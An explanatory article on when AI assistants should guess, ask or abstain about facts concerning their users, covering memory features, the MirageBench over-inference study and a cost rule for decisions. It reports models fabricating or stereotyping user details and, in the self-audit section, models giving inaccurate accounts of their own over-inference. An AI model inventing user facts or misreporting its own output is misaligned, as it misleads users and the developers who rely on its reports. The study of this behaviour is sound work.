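# When AI assistants should refuse to guess facts about the user

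## Background: what an assistant knows about its user and how it fills the gaps

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in everyday language. Much of that work depends on facts about the user. A cover letter needs a work history, a restaurant suggestion needs some idea of what the user eats, and a form needs an address. Often the assistant lacks the fact, but its language model (the part that writes the text) can produce a plausible one anyway. A user claim is anything an assistant says, stores or acts on as true of its user, and a user claim produced this way has little or no evidence to support it.

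Take the request "When was my last tetanus shot?" Suppose the user has never told the assistant the date and has connected no medical records. In an earlier conversation, though, she mentioned that she stepped on a nail in 2021 and spent the evening in an emergency room. The assistant could respond in five ways:

- An invented date: "Your last tetanus shot was on March 14, 2019." Nothing she has said or shared points to that day.
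- An inferred date stated as fact: "Your last tetanus shot was in 2021." Emergency rooms often give the shot for puncture wounds, so there is a reason for the year, but the reply leaves the reason out.
- A flagged assumption: "Probably 2021. I'm assuming the emergency room gave you one after the nail, which you haven't told me."
- A clarifying question: "Did the emergency room give you a tetanus shot in 2021?"
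- An abstention: "I don't know. You haven't told me, and I can't see your medical records. Your doctor's office should have the date."

Her remark about the nail is evidence, meaning something the user has said or that the records she has shared show. "You stepped on a nail in 2021" would be a stated claim because it restates her words. The year of the shot is an inferred claim because it goes beyond what she said, even if the inference is reasonable. An inferred claim is a guess when its evidence is too weak for the use the assistant makes of it. The evidence for 2021 may be strong enough for a casual answer that she will check with her doctor anyway, but it is too weak if she has a fresh cut and is deciding whether to skip a booster.

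Under the grading rules in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), any specific value that a model gives for a fact it doesn't know, such as an invented date, counts as a hallucination (false or made-up output), even if the value happens to be correct. Hedged values count as hallucinations too. That rule is too strict for an assistant talking to a user, because the user can correct an assumption that the assistant flags.

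### Why a likely answer comes out as a fact about the user

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it by and about people other than the user. The program normally has to supply any information about the user as additional text along with her question.

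Suppose a model has begun a sentence with "Your last tetanus shot was in". A year will almost certainly follow. If the text given to the model contains no date, the model assigns probabilities to years based on what is common among people in general. Adults commonly get a booster every ten years, so most of the probability falls within the last decade. Suppose the most likely year gets 20 percent. The program picks a year, and the sentence reads as it would if the user's vaccination card had been in the text. The user can't tell from the sentence that the year is a guess based on other people, or that even the most likely year had only a 20 percent probability.

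*Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a paper for individual chatbot users, lists random word selection as a cause of hallucination, along with errors in the training data and training that favors answers people like to hear. Random selection can't be the full explanation, because a program that always picked the most likely token would output the most common year every time, with no more evidence for it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues set the randomness to zero in five models and gave them factual questions with a key detail removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the detail or declined to answer about a third of the time, and answered the rest of the time. Those questions are about the world rather than the user, but the asker still has the missing detail.

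A little evidence can make the problem worse, because it gives the model something to extrapolate from. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, illustrate this with a person who reveals three things: a job as a software engineer, a weekend of rock climbing, and a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. From these, a personalized model might describe someone who lives in a modern minimalist apartment, prefers nature trips to city tours, is probably single and likes indie rock. Some of that may be a passable bet about software engineers who climb. None of it is evidence about this one. (In their tests, at least 35 percent of the user claims from every one of twelve models rested on a stereotype or on nothing.)

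A model can also respond "I don't know," and developers can train it to do so more often. But the procedure for generating text has no step that checks whether a date came from the user or is just a typical date.

### Where an assistant gets facts about its user

An assistant learns about its user most directly from the current conversation. The user can write standing instructions, which the assistant applies to every conversation. Memory is a set of notes about the user that the assistant reads in later conversations, and many assistants can also draw on the past chats themselves. Connected accounts add mail, calendars, photos and files. Some companies also use account data, such as the user's location or age.

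Each of these could help answer the tetanus question, but each could also mislead. The user might have mentioned the nail in a past chat. Her mail might contain a pharmacy's confirmation of a vaccination appointment, which shows only that she booked it. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper on the system that connects Gemini to a user's apps, Venkatachary (2026) concedes that the model often treats a transaction record as a completed action. For example, it may take a confirmation email as proof that the user attended an event and miss the later cancellation.

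A model may also have access to a source without having read it. Venkatachary explains that a user's mail and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than what a model can take in at once, so Google's system searches for the pieces that seem relevant and passes those to the model. The search can miss things, so if Gemini reports no tetanus record, there may still be one in the user's mailbox.

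The main products combine these sources differently. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT saves some memories at the user's request and others without being asked.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and saves notes by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default it leaves out health and other sensitive subjects, so it might never record the nail or the emergency room. On a paid plan, Claude could still find them by searching past chats.

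With memory on, Gemini may use sensitive details that the user gave in past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and it turns those chats into what Google calls "personalised insights". Eligible users can also connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their Search and Maps data. Google advertises that Gemini can draw insights from these sources about the user's relationships as well. The connected apps are off until the user links them. However, the past-chats setting was on by default when Google extended it to everyone in Canada, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

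Microsoft lists three kinds of material that Microsoft 365 Copilot stores: saved memories, custom instructions and "details inferred from chat history". Only the last is labelled as inferred, but the user may not have asked for a saved memory to be kept, because Copilot also saves key information from chats automatically.

Meta AI can infer things about a user before a conversation begins. Its memory for one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger dates from the end of 2024, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Besides remembered details, Meta uses the age and gender on a person's profile, their location, and interests inferred from their activity across its products, including the ads they view. Someone who lingers on an ad for baby clothes may be expecting a child or buying a present.

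### Biography, preferences and records

The assistant may lack a piece of the user's biography, a preference or a record. Biography covers who the user is and what has happened to them, including jobs, family, illnesses and where they live. Preferences cover what they like and how they want things done. Records are facts that can be checked in a document or database, such as a policy number or the date of an injection.

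A record has one right answer that someone can look up, and the plausibility of a guess is almost no evidence that it is correct. Woodward (2026), in Google's product announcement *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes reaching the counter of a tire shop without the license plate number of the family minivan. Gemini found the seven-digit number in a photo. If it had made up seven digits at random, the chance of a match would have been one in ten million. A random guess at the date of a tetanus shot given in the past ten years has about one chance in 3,650 of being right. A lookup can also fail, for example if the photo shows a neighbor's car, but someone can check the photo.

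Questions about a user's life usually have a right answer too, but the answer can change, and often no document contains it. Venkatachary's list of known faults in Gemini's system includes mistaking a mother for a grandmother and suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Old emails may contain strong evidence of the marriage, but the user is a better source, and the assistant would need to ask only one question to find out.

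A user may not yet have a preference for the assistant to find out. A person who has never slept on a train, for example, has no settled view about which bunk to book. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which an assistant trained to ask about preferences repeatedly begins its questions with "You mentioned", followed by things the user never mentioned. The user replies twice that they have no strong preference, and once that whatever the assistant thinks best will do. This user is played by a language model that doesn't challenge the false premise, so the replies are poor evidence about real people. But the conversation does show that an assistant asking about a preference can both invent a statement by the user and wrongly assume that the user has a preference to report.

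When a preference is unsettled, or a wrong guess would do little harm, a sensible inference can serve the user better than another question. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. If they don't want Thai that day, they can pick something else. At the tire shop, Gemini also suggested all-weather tires after finding family road trips to Oklahoma in the photos, which Woodward had not asked it to consider. An assistant that only restated what its user had said would not have made either suggestion.

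In the same January 2026 announcement, Woodward warned that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there only out of love for a son. The photos are genuine, and most people would draw the same conclusion from them. More photos would not help much, because a parent who goes along every weekend accumulates as many as a keen golfer does. A different sort of evidence, such as a remark from the user, would help. The golf example is Google's illustration rather than a logged incident, but Venkatachary reports that testers did see the model attribute other people's tastes to the user. Venkatachary's example is a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a birthday present for a brother.

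### Errors that only the user can catch

Most writing about hallucination concerns errors about the world. For example, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the claim by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of a planet outside the solar system. Anyone could check that claim against NASA's records and find earlier images. A guess that a particular parent loves golf can't be looked up this way, but the parent can usually correct it immediately if it's wrong.

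The tetanus question is an exception. The user asked because she does not remember the date, so she can't check the answer from memory. She would have to call the clinic, and once an assistant has given her an exact date, she no longer has a reason to call.

A user can correct an assistant's mistake about her only if she sees it. "You love golf" in a reply is easy to catch. But ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, and OpenAI gives the example of using dietary preferences to refine a search for restaurants. If ChatGPT has wrongly recorded that the user is a vegetarian, the search may leave out steakhouses, and nothing in the resulting list of real restaurants would show her the mistake.

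The companies give users some ways to see what information a reply used. ChatGPT can show the chats, memories, files and emails that contributed to a reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not include every factor and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details. Claude links to the past chats it has searched and, according to Anthropic, lists everything in its memory for the user to read and edit. Woodward says Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used, and the user can ask for more if it doesn't.

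The wording of a reply often doesn't show that the assistant has guessed. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from their questions, the five models still attempted 471 answers. Only 27 of those answers included the model's assumption or a note that something was missing.

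## Telling a supported claim from a guess

To find the guesses in a reply, a checker has to compare it with what the user said. The checker splits the reply into individual claims about the user, lists the evidence, and identifies which evidence, if any, supports each claim.

### Sorting the claims in a reply

The software engineer whose cat knocked over the coffee is Alex Chen, a persona (an invented user) in MirageBench. Sun and colleagues built this test to measure how often models make unsupported claims about users. Alex also told the assistant that they work at a startup in Seattle and that last weekend's climbing was "amazing".

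Suppose the assistant then writes, "You're a Seattle software engineer who reads science fiction in a modern apartment." Each part of that sentence needs its own verdict, because Alex supplied the first part and the rest has no source. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for checking text against a source document, splits a sentence into statements that a checker can test against the document and cannot divide into smaller statements that are true or false separately. The sentence passes only if every statement has support.

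Language models can split a text into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer texts. They found one factual error and 13 claims that a reader could not interpret without the surrounding text. How finely to split a text is less settled. "Warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants" could be one unsupported claim or three, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a text's score changes with the number of claims. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per reply in its own MirageBench replies, while the judge model found 12.

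The list of evidence for a claim about the user should leave out the assistant's own earlier remarks and any material that the user supplied only for a task. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) describes a model that credited a user with five years of marketing experience based on a fictional cover letter.

Sun and colleagues put each claim in one of four classes. A grounded claim restates what the user said. A reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotype claim fills the gap with what is supposedly typical of the user's occupation or demographic group, and a fabricated claim has no basis in the evidence at all. Stereotype and fabricated claims together make up over-inference. Eight claims about Alex sort as follows:

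| Claim | What licenses it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| You work as a software engineer | Alex said so | Grounded |
| You enjoy rock climbing | Alex called last weekend's climb amazing | Grounded |
| You live in or near Seattle | The startup is there | Reasonable |
| You drink coffee | The cat spilled Alex's coffee | Reasonable |
| Your apartment has a modern and functional design | A common idea of software engineers | Stereotype |
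| You read science fiction | A common idea of software engineers | Stereotype |
| You cook Italian food | Nothing | Fabricated |
| You want to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure | Nothing | Fabricated |

The climbing, apartment and partner claims are Sun and colleagues' own examples of their classes. The other placements follow from the definitions.

The reasonable claims also depend on generalizations, such as that most people live near their jobs. But if one of those claims were false, Alex would probably have said something else. Someone who never drinks coffee, for example, would seldom have a cup for the cat to knock over. The guess about the apartment fails this check, because someone with a cluttered Victorian apartment could have said the same things about the job, the climb and the cat. The inference from the golf photos in Google's example fails it too.

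The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. "You enjoy rock climbing" infers a lasting taste from one good day, so a strict rater might call it reasonable rather than grounded. Sun and colleagues accept "might be a night owl" as reasonable for a user who was still watching anime at 4 a.m., although the user's "oops" suggests the night was unusual.

Grounded claims are stated, and the other three classes are inferred. Even a reasonable claim can be a guess if its use requires enough certainty, as when an assistant enters Seattle on Alex's tax return.

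### True claims and likely claims

Alex's full profile, which no assistant in the test saw, includes reading science fiction and cooking Italian food, so both claims in the table are true. Sun and colleagues still count them as over-inference because nothing the assistant saw supported them. The same method would produce the same claims about other software engineers with cats, and many of those claims would be false. The judge model records whether a claim matches the profile separately from whether it has support. An assistant in real use has no such profile to compare with, so it can only check whether a claim has support.

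A claim can be highly probable and still lack the support needed to state it flatly. Suppose you hold one of 20 million lottery tickets and only one will win. According to *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996), you may say "It's probably a loser", but you aren't in a position to say "It's a loser." A common explanation in philosophy is that people should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that, on this view, a speaker who switches from a flat statement to "probably" is falling back on a weaker claim. An assistant can do the same if it has grounds for saying "probably".

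Courts sometimes have statistics about a group but must reach a verdict about one person. In a case from *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, a football club sells 100 tickets and counts 1,000 spectators, then sues a spectator named Hatter for gate-crashing. The only evidence is that nine in ten spectators gate-crashed. Most people feel that a finding against Hatter would be wrong, and a common reason is that the figure proves nothing about Hatter in particular. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* describes a similar case, in which a driver can say only that a cab ran her off the road in a town with two cab companies. The same problem applies to the claim about Alex's apartment. Even if nine in ten software engineers lived in modern apartments, Alex has said nothing to show that Alex is one of them.

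Group averages seldom come close to nine in ten for the traits that distinguish one person from another. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a study of 124 people who answered a 141-item questionnaire, in which demographics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in how alike two people's answers were. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate the differences between people. Models given only a person's demographics recovered about 2 percent of those differences, and a much fuller description raised the figure to only 4.4 percent in the main test. Both results concern questionnaire answers, not facts such as whether someone lives in an apartment, and some traits surely follow occupation more closely. Still, filling gaps with the average produces guesses that sound plausible for nearly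 everyone but give little information about any individual.

### What MirageBench measured

MirageBench applies the four classes to 150 personas. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, and three revealed facts. Sun and colleagues wrote eight personas by hand, took 70 from an existing dataset and generated the other 72 with a language model. Fifty personas fit common stereotypes (such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga), 50 defy them (such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting), and 50 do neither.

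Twelve models from seven families performed six tasks for every persona, which makes 900 replies per model. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve, acted as the judge model. It split the replies into 143,616 user claims, about 13 per reply, and sorted them using only the three facts as evidence. (A separate pilot with two personas tracked how inferred notes build up in memory over eight rounds.) The main measure is

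$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotype claims} + \text{fabricated claims}}{\text{all user claims}}$$

The eight claims about Alex would score 50 percent (4/8). The twelve models averaged 41.6 percent, ranging from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average, 31.1 percent of a model's claims were fabricated and 10.5 percent were stereotypes. Only about a quarter restated something the persona had said.

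The rate depended heavily on the task (all figures are percentages of claims, pooled across models):

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
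| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0 | 35.3 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0 | 32.9 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 27.0 |

A gift suggestion can start from something the user said, such as a chalk bag for someone who climbs, but nothing Alex said describes a room. All twelve models over-inferred most often on the home task and least often on the gift task, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro over-inferred in 52.5 percent of its claims about homes. The best and worst models differ by less than 14 points overall, while the gift and home tasks differ by almost 31. A designer would therefore learn more by finding out which requests lead models to invent facts than by picking the best of these models.

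Models over-inferred more about personas who fit stereotypes than about those who defied them, 44.8 percent against 37.0 percent, and the gap was in the same direction for all twelve models. The models never saw the profiles, so the difference most likely comes from the revealed facts. Derek Park, one of the personas who defy stereotypes, mentions a student who learned to tie their shoes, a scarf knitted for a girlfriend and a 500-pound deadlift. Few stereotypes fit all three facts, which probably gives a model less to extrapolate from. The rate for neutral personas was 43.9 percent, close to the rate for stereotypical ones, so unusual facts seem to reduce over-inference more than typical facts increase it. The judge did see the profiles, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out that this influenced some borderline cases. But a stereotyped claim is more likely to contradict the profile of someone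 who defies the stereotype, so that influence should have narrowed the gap.

### Why models go beyond the evidence

Sun and colleagues attribute over-inference to reply length, population averages and genre. A longer reply makes more claims from the same three facts. When the models audited their own replies, length correlated with over-inference at 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

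Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a similar decline for facts about the world. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at 500. They then planted an error in the opening sentence to test whether it would lead to more errors, but the accuracy of the rest hardly changed. Staying on one topic did lower accuracy, which suggests that a model uses its most reliable facts early and continues with less reliable ones. If the same happens with facts about the user, an assistant that has only three such facts will run out within a sentence or two.

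Length can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini made almost the same number of claims in MirageBench, 10,416 and 10,408, but their over-inference rates were 38.5 and 45.1 percent.

When the model has no more facts about the user, it draws on averages from its training text, which is where the modern apartment comes from. Guesses can also come from the genre. A recommendation letter has to cite achievements, and three casual remarks contain none, so the models wrote that the user had "mentored junior colleagues". In the letters, fabricated claims outnumbered stereotypes by five to one, which fits the idea that the models were filling in what a letter requires rather than drawing on associations with the user's occupation. Sun and colleagues did not vary length, averages and genre separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

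### Asking a model to check itself

Models did far better when asked directly what they could infer. Sun and colleagues gave each model the three facts and asked for every claim it could reasonably infer, with a reason and a note of whether the claim was stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of these claims incorrect. Sun and colleagues call the gap between this result and the task results "behavioral dishonesty", because the models can recognize unwarranted inferences and still produce them. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since a model writing a convincing letter has to keep going after it runs out of reasonable inferences, while a model listing them can stop. The result does show that the same models can stay close to the evidence. A designer could have the assistant list the supported claims first and write only from the list, though Sun and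 colleagues did not test this.

MirageBench also had each model audit its replies after writing them, by extracting its own claims and sorting them into the four classes. To test the audits, Sun and colleagues split each model's replies at the median level of over-inference, as measured by the judge. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that the audit gives a random reply from the half with more over-inference a higher over-inference rate than a random reply from the other half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.58 (Qwen3-8B) to 0.83 (Qwen3.6-plus), and eight of the twelve reached at least 0.75.

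An audit of that quality can help a developer decide which of one model's replies to recheck. It can't reliably pick out the bad claims within a reply, because the scores are for whole replies. The scores may also overstate how good the audits are, because an auditor would do fairly well across these six tasks just by noticing that descriptions of homes contain more invented details than gift suggestions do.

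When the twelve models audited their own claims, those that reported more over-inference tended to have less of it according to the judge. The rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, where 1 would mean that both rates rank the models in the same order and −1 that they rank them in opposite orders. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0 percent of its own claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7 percent that way. Kimi-K2.5 reported the highest rate of any model, 58.2 percent, but the judge's figure was 43.1 percent. The model with the lowest self-reported rate had the highest judged rate.

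It is unclear how general this pattern is. With only twelve models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relation at all. The result also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, which reported the lowest rates. Without them, the correlation is only −0.33. But even if there were no correlation, self-reported rates would be useless for choosing between models. Sun and colleagues suspect that some models apply the label "reasonable" more generously than others.

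Checking claims is harder in real conversations. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract attributes from users' chat histories and asked human annotators to mark the problematic ones. Five models, given the same instructions as the annotators, caught between 23 and 58 percent of the problematic attributes. When the prompt warned against the common errors, GPT-5.4 caught 97 percent, but more than half of the attributes it flagged were fine. A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught 93 percent with fewer false alarms.

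### How much the 41.6 percent depends on the test

MirageBench pushes models toward invention by instructing them to "be specific and personalized", even in some tasks that have no answer both honest and specific. A user who asks the assistant to describe "what you think my apartment/home looks like" has invited a guess and will read the answer as one, but the four classes don't account for that. Even the request itself doesn't count as evidence, so when a user asks for a weekend itinerary, "You're planning a weekend trip" is classed as fabricated. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rate an upper bound for tasks that presuppose a lot. Leaving out the home and letter tasks lowers the pooled rate of unsupported claims from 41.8 percent to about 34 percent, and the remaining tasks include ordinary ones such as planning a weekend or choosing a present.

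The measure also leaves out whether a reply is useful. A model could lower its rate by only restating the three facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether replies stick to a given document, deals with this by failing replies that are too vague to answer the request.

That benchmark uses two judge models from different companies to limit bias, whereas MirageBench uses only Claude Opus 4.7. That judge graded Claude Opus 4.6, which came out second lowest at 35.4 percent. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models and found that judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), judges rated their own outputs about 3 percent higher on average. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found no such favoritism. None of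 these tests involved sorting user claims or comparing two Claude versions. Still, a few points would be enough to change the order of the models, so the ranking near the top means little. Another judge might also raise or lower the scores overall. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), different judge models agreed with one another 76 percent of the time, while a single judge agreed with itself on repeated trials 86 percent of the time.

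One human annotator labeled 400 of MirageBench's claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. The disagreements suggest that the judge was lenient. The annotator moved 14 of 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable to stereotype or fabricated, but accepted only six of 200 that the judge had placed in those two categories. If those proportions held across the benchmark, the mean would rise from 41.6 percent to between 45 and 46 percent.

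Because MirageBench limits the evidence to three facts, it tests how an assistant handles a new user. An assistant with months of conversation to draw on could restate more facts, but it could also misread more. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,225 extracted attributes that their annotators had doubted or rejected, most of them from real users' chats. In 54 percent of these, the model had stretched narrow evidence into a lasting trait, as when it recorded that a user "is learning French" after one translation request. The annotators often disagreed about which attributes were acceptable (their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so any over-inference rate depends partly on how strict the grader is.

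## Deciding whether to guess, ask or leave the gap

Whether an assistant has enough evidence to fill a gap depends on how serious a mistake would be and on the alternatives. The assistant could ask the user, or leave the gap and say so, but both options have drawbacks too.

### The cost rule

Suppose the assistant lacks a fact but has a likely value for it. Let *p* be the probability that the value is right, *W* the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, *Q* the cost of asking the user, and *B* the cost of leaving a blank. Assume for now that a right value costs nothing and that the user can answer the question correctly. Filling in the value then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because the assistant pays *W* only when the value is wrong. The assistant should fill it in only if

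$$(1-p)\,W < Q \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)\,W < B$$

and should otherwise choose the cheaper of asking and leaving a blank. Solving for *p* shows how sure the assistant has to be:

$$p > 1 - \frac{\min(Q, B)}{W}$$

An inferred claim that fails this test is a guess. The drawbacks can be measured in any single unit. The cases below use the bother of answering one short question as the unit.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analyzed the choice between guessing and leaving a gap in pattern-recognition systems, which may reject a doubtful pattern instead of naming it. The best such system rejects a pattern when the probability of its top answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, added the option of asking the user. Horvitz's program LookOut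 read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It went ahead if the probability was high, did nothing if it was low, and asked the user if it was in between.

### Three cases

A user asks the assistant to order a coffee, and past orders make an oat-milk latte 90 percent likely to be right. Getting the wrong coffee is about as bad as answering two questions, so *W* is 2 and *Q* is 1. The expected inconvenience of guessing is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1 for asking. Guessing would be better than asking as long as the assistant was more than 50 percent sure of the order.

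The same user then asks for help booking a doctor's appointment, and the clinic asks about drug allergies. She has never mentioned one, so suppose "none" is 97 percent likely to be right. That guess is safer than the coffee one in terms of probability, but a wrong answer could put her in the hospital. With *W* at 1,000, filling in "none" has an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, compared with 1 for asking. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but asking is better as long as *W* is above about 33. If she can't be reached, leaving the box blank is the next best choice, because a nurse will probably ask about an empty box but may not question "none".

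For the allergy, the assistant would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure. The next section covers whether a model can estimate *p* at all, but an estimate this extreme is hard even to check. A developer would need about 3,000 such cases in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. So for facts like this one, the assistant should ask, no matter how confident the model seems.

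In the third case, a user wants a weekend itinerary and hasn't said whether she will have a car. Suppose that four in five people who make such requests have one, that a plan built around a car she doesn't have would cause her 20 units of inconvenience, and that the question would cause 2 because she has to think about it. Assuming a car without telling her would cause an expected 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, so asking is better.

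The assistant could also assume the car and tell her so. Let *c* be the chance that the user notices a wrong assumption in time, and *R* the cost of repairing it. The expected cost of a flagged assumption is

$$(1-p)\,\bigl[cR + (1-c)W\bigr]$$

If users catch 70 percent of the errors and a repair costs 1, this comes to 0.2 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20) = 1.34, which beats both the question and the silent assumption. Here are the three cases side by side, with the same catch rate and repair cost:

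| Case | *p* | *W* | Fill in silently | Fill in and flag | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee order | 0.90 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Drug allergy | 0.97 | 1,000 | 30 | 9.02 | 1 |
| Car for the trip | 0.80 | 20 | 4 | 1.34 | 2 |

The column for flagging doesn't include the effort of reading the flag. For the coffee, flagging saves only 0.07, which is probably less than that effort. For the allergy, flagging is far worse than asking, and users would have to catch about 97 percent of the errors before it became the better choice.

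The travel result is the fragile one, because asking becomes the better choice again if users catch fewer than about 53 percent of wrong assumptions. Users may well catch more than that if a line at the top of the itinerary reads "I've assumed you'll have a car", but they may not if the same words are in a footnote below two days of plans. A designer who relies on flags should therefore measure how often users notice them.

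### When the user can't answer

The rule assumed that the user knows the answer. Let *k* be the probability that she does, *Q* the loss from asking, and *A* the loss from the better of the two alternatives, filling in the value or leaving a blank. If she doesn't know, the assistant still has to choose one of those alternatives, so the expected loss from asking is *Q* + (1 − *k*)*A*. Asking is worthwhile only if this is less than *A*, which simplifies to *Q* < *kA*.

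The choice of question matters, as the case of the user who asked about her last tetanus shot shows. She doesn't remember the date, so there is perhaps a 5 percent chance that she can supply it. If the burden of a blank is 5 (she has to call her doctor) and the burden of a question is 1, *kA* is only 0.25, and asking her for the date is a waste of time. But she may well remember whether the emergency room gave her an injection after she stepped on the nail. If the chance of that is 60 percent, *kA* is 3, and the question is worth asking.

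### A probable value is not always a supported one

The rule uses probabilities, which can be based entirely on a group the user belongs to. Does a high enough *p* then justify the stereotyped guess that Alex Chen, the software engineer from MirageBench, has a modern apartment?

An assistant can use what is typical of a user's group for some purposes. If it has to choose which furniture to show Alex first, it can go by the group, because Alex can scroll past the result. It still needs evidence about Alex before it says "your apartment is modern." People may also resent an inference from their job or their looks even when it is correct, so a right value can do harm, which the rule assumed it couldn't. If that harm is *C*, the harm from a wrong value is *W*, and the value has probability *p* of being right, the expected harm of filling it in rises to *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*. For sensitive traits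 such as religion or health, *C* can be large enough to rule out an inference that is almost certainly right.

### Ten small inferences

Even if each guess is likely enough to be right on its own, the whole set may not be. If an assistant fills in ten independent facts, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. On average, one will be wrong. For a 90 percent chance that all ten are right, each would have to be about 99 percent likely to be right.

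Whether this matters depends on what one error does. If the assistant guesses coffee orders for ten colleagues, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the total expected inconvenience is 10 × 0.2 = 2, compared with 10 for asking ten separate questions, so it should guess. But if one wrong entry spoils the whole result, as it might on a visa application, all ten guesses must be right, and the chance of that is only 35 percent. The assistant should weigh that risk against the inconvenience of showing the user all ten values at once, which is much less than that of asking ten separate questions.

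Guesses about a user are seldom independent. A plan that assumes the user has a car may also assume that they can drive, want to stay outside the city and won't mind a trailhead ten miles from the nearest bus stop. These assumptions tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that all of them are right is therefore higher than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest, but when the plan fails, several of them are likely to be wrong at once. Asking about the car would settle most of them, so the assistant should look for the assumption on which the others depend and ask about that one.

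### The case for inferring

Questions tire people, and needless ones make them answer later questions less carefully. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, warns that users who must confirm every trivial action may fall into the habit of confirming everything. An assistant that first checks the coffee, the cup size and the pickup time teaches its user to click "yes" automatically, even when it then asks about an allergy.

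People also often can't say what they want until they see something, and in those cases showing them a draft works better than asking. Someone who has no answer to "What tone would you like for the cover letter?" may know at once that a draft is too stiff.

The broadest argument for guessing is that an assistant can't understand a request without inferring things about the person who made it. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe hasn't said that they own a stove or want to eat today, and they wouldn't want to be asked. The 2025 Model Spec told models to assume that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person, partly to avoid such questions. Personalization replaces that average with what is known about the particular user.

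### The case for asking

The assistant's mistakes harm the user, usually after a delay. A user annoyed by a question may close the app immediately, which the developer can count. But if a user books a hotel that can't be reached without a car, they find out weeks later and may not trace the problem back to the assistant. A developer who tunes an assistant on what is easy to measure will therefore tend to overestimate *Q* and underestimate *W*.

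Users never notice many errors. If an assistant wrongly assumes a user is vegetarian and leaves steakhouses out of a restaurant search, the user doesn't see the search and so can't correct it as they could a draft they were reading.

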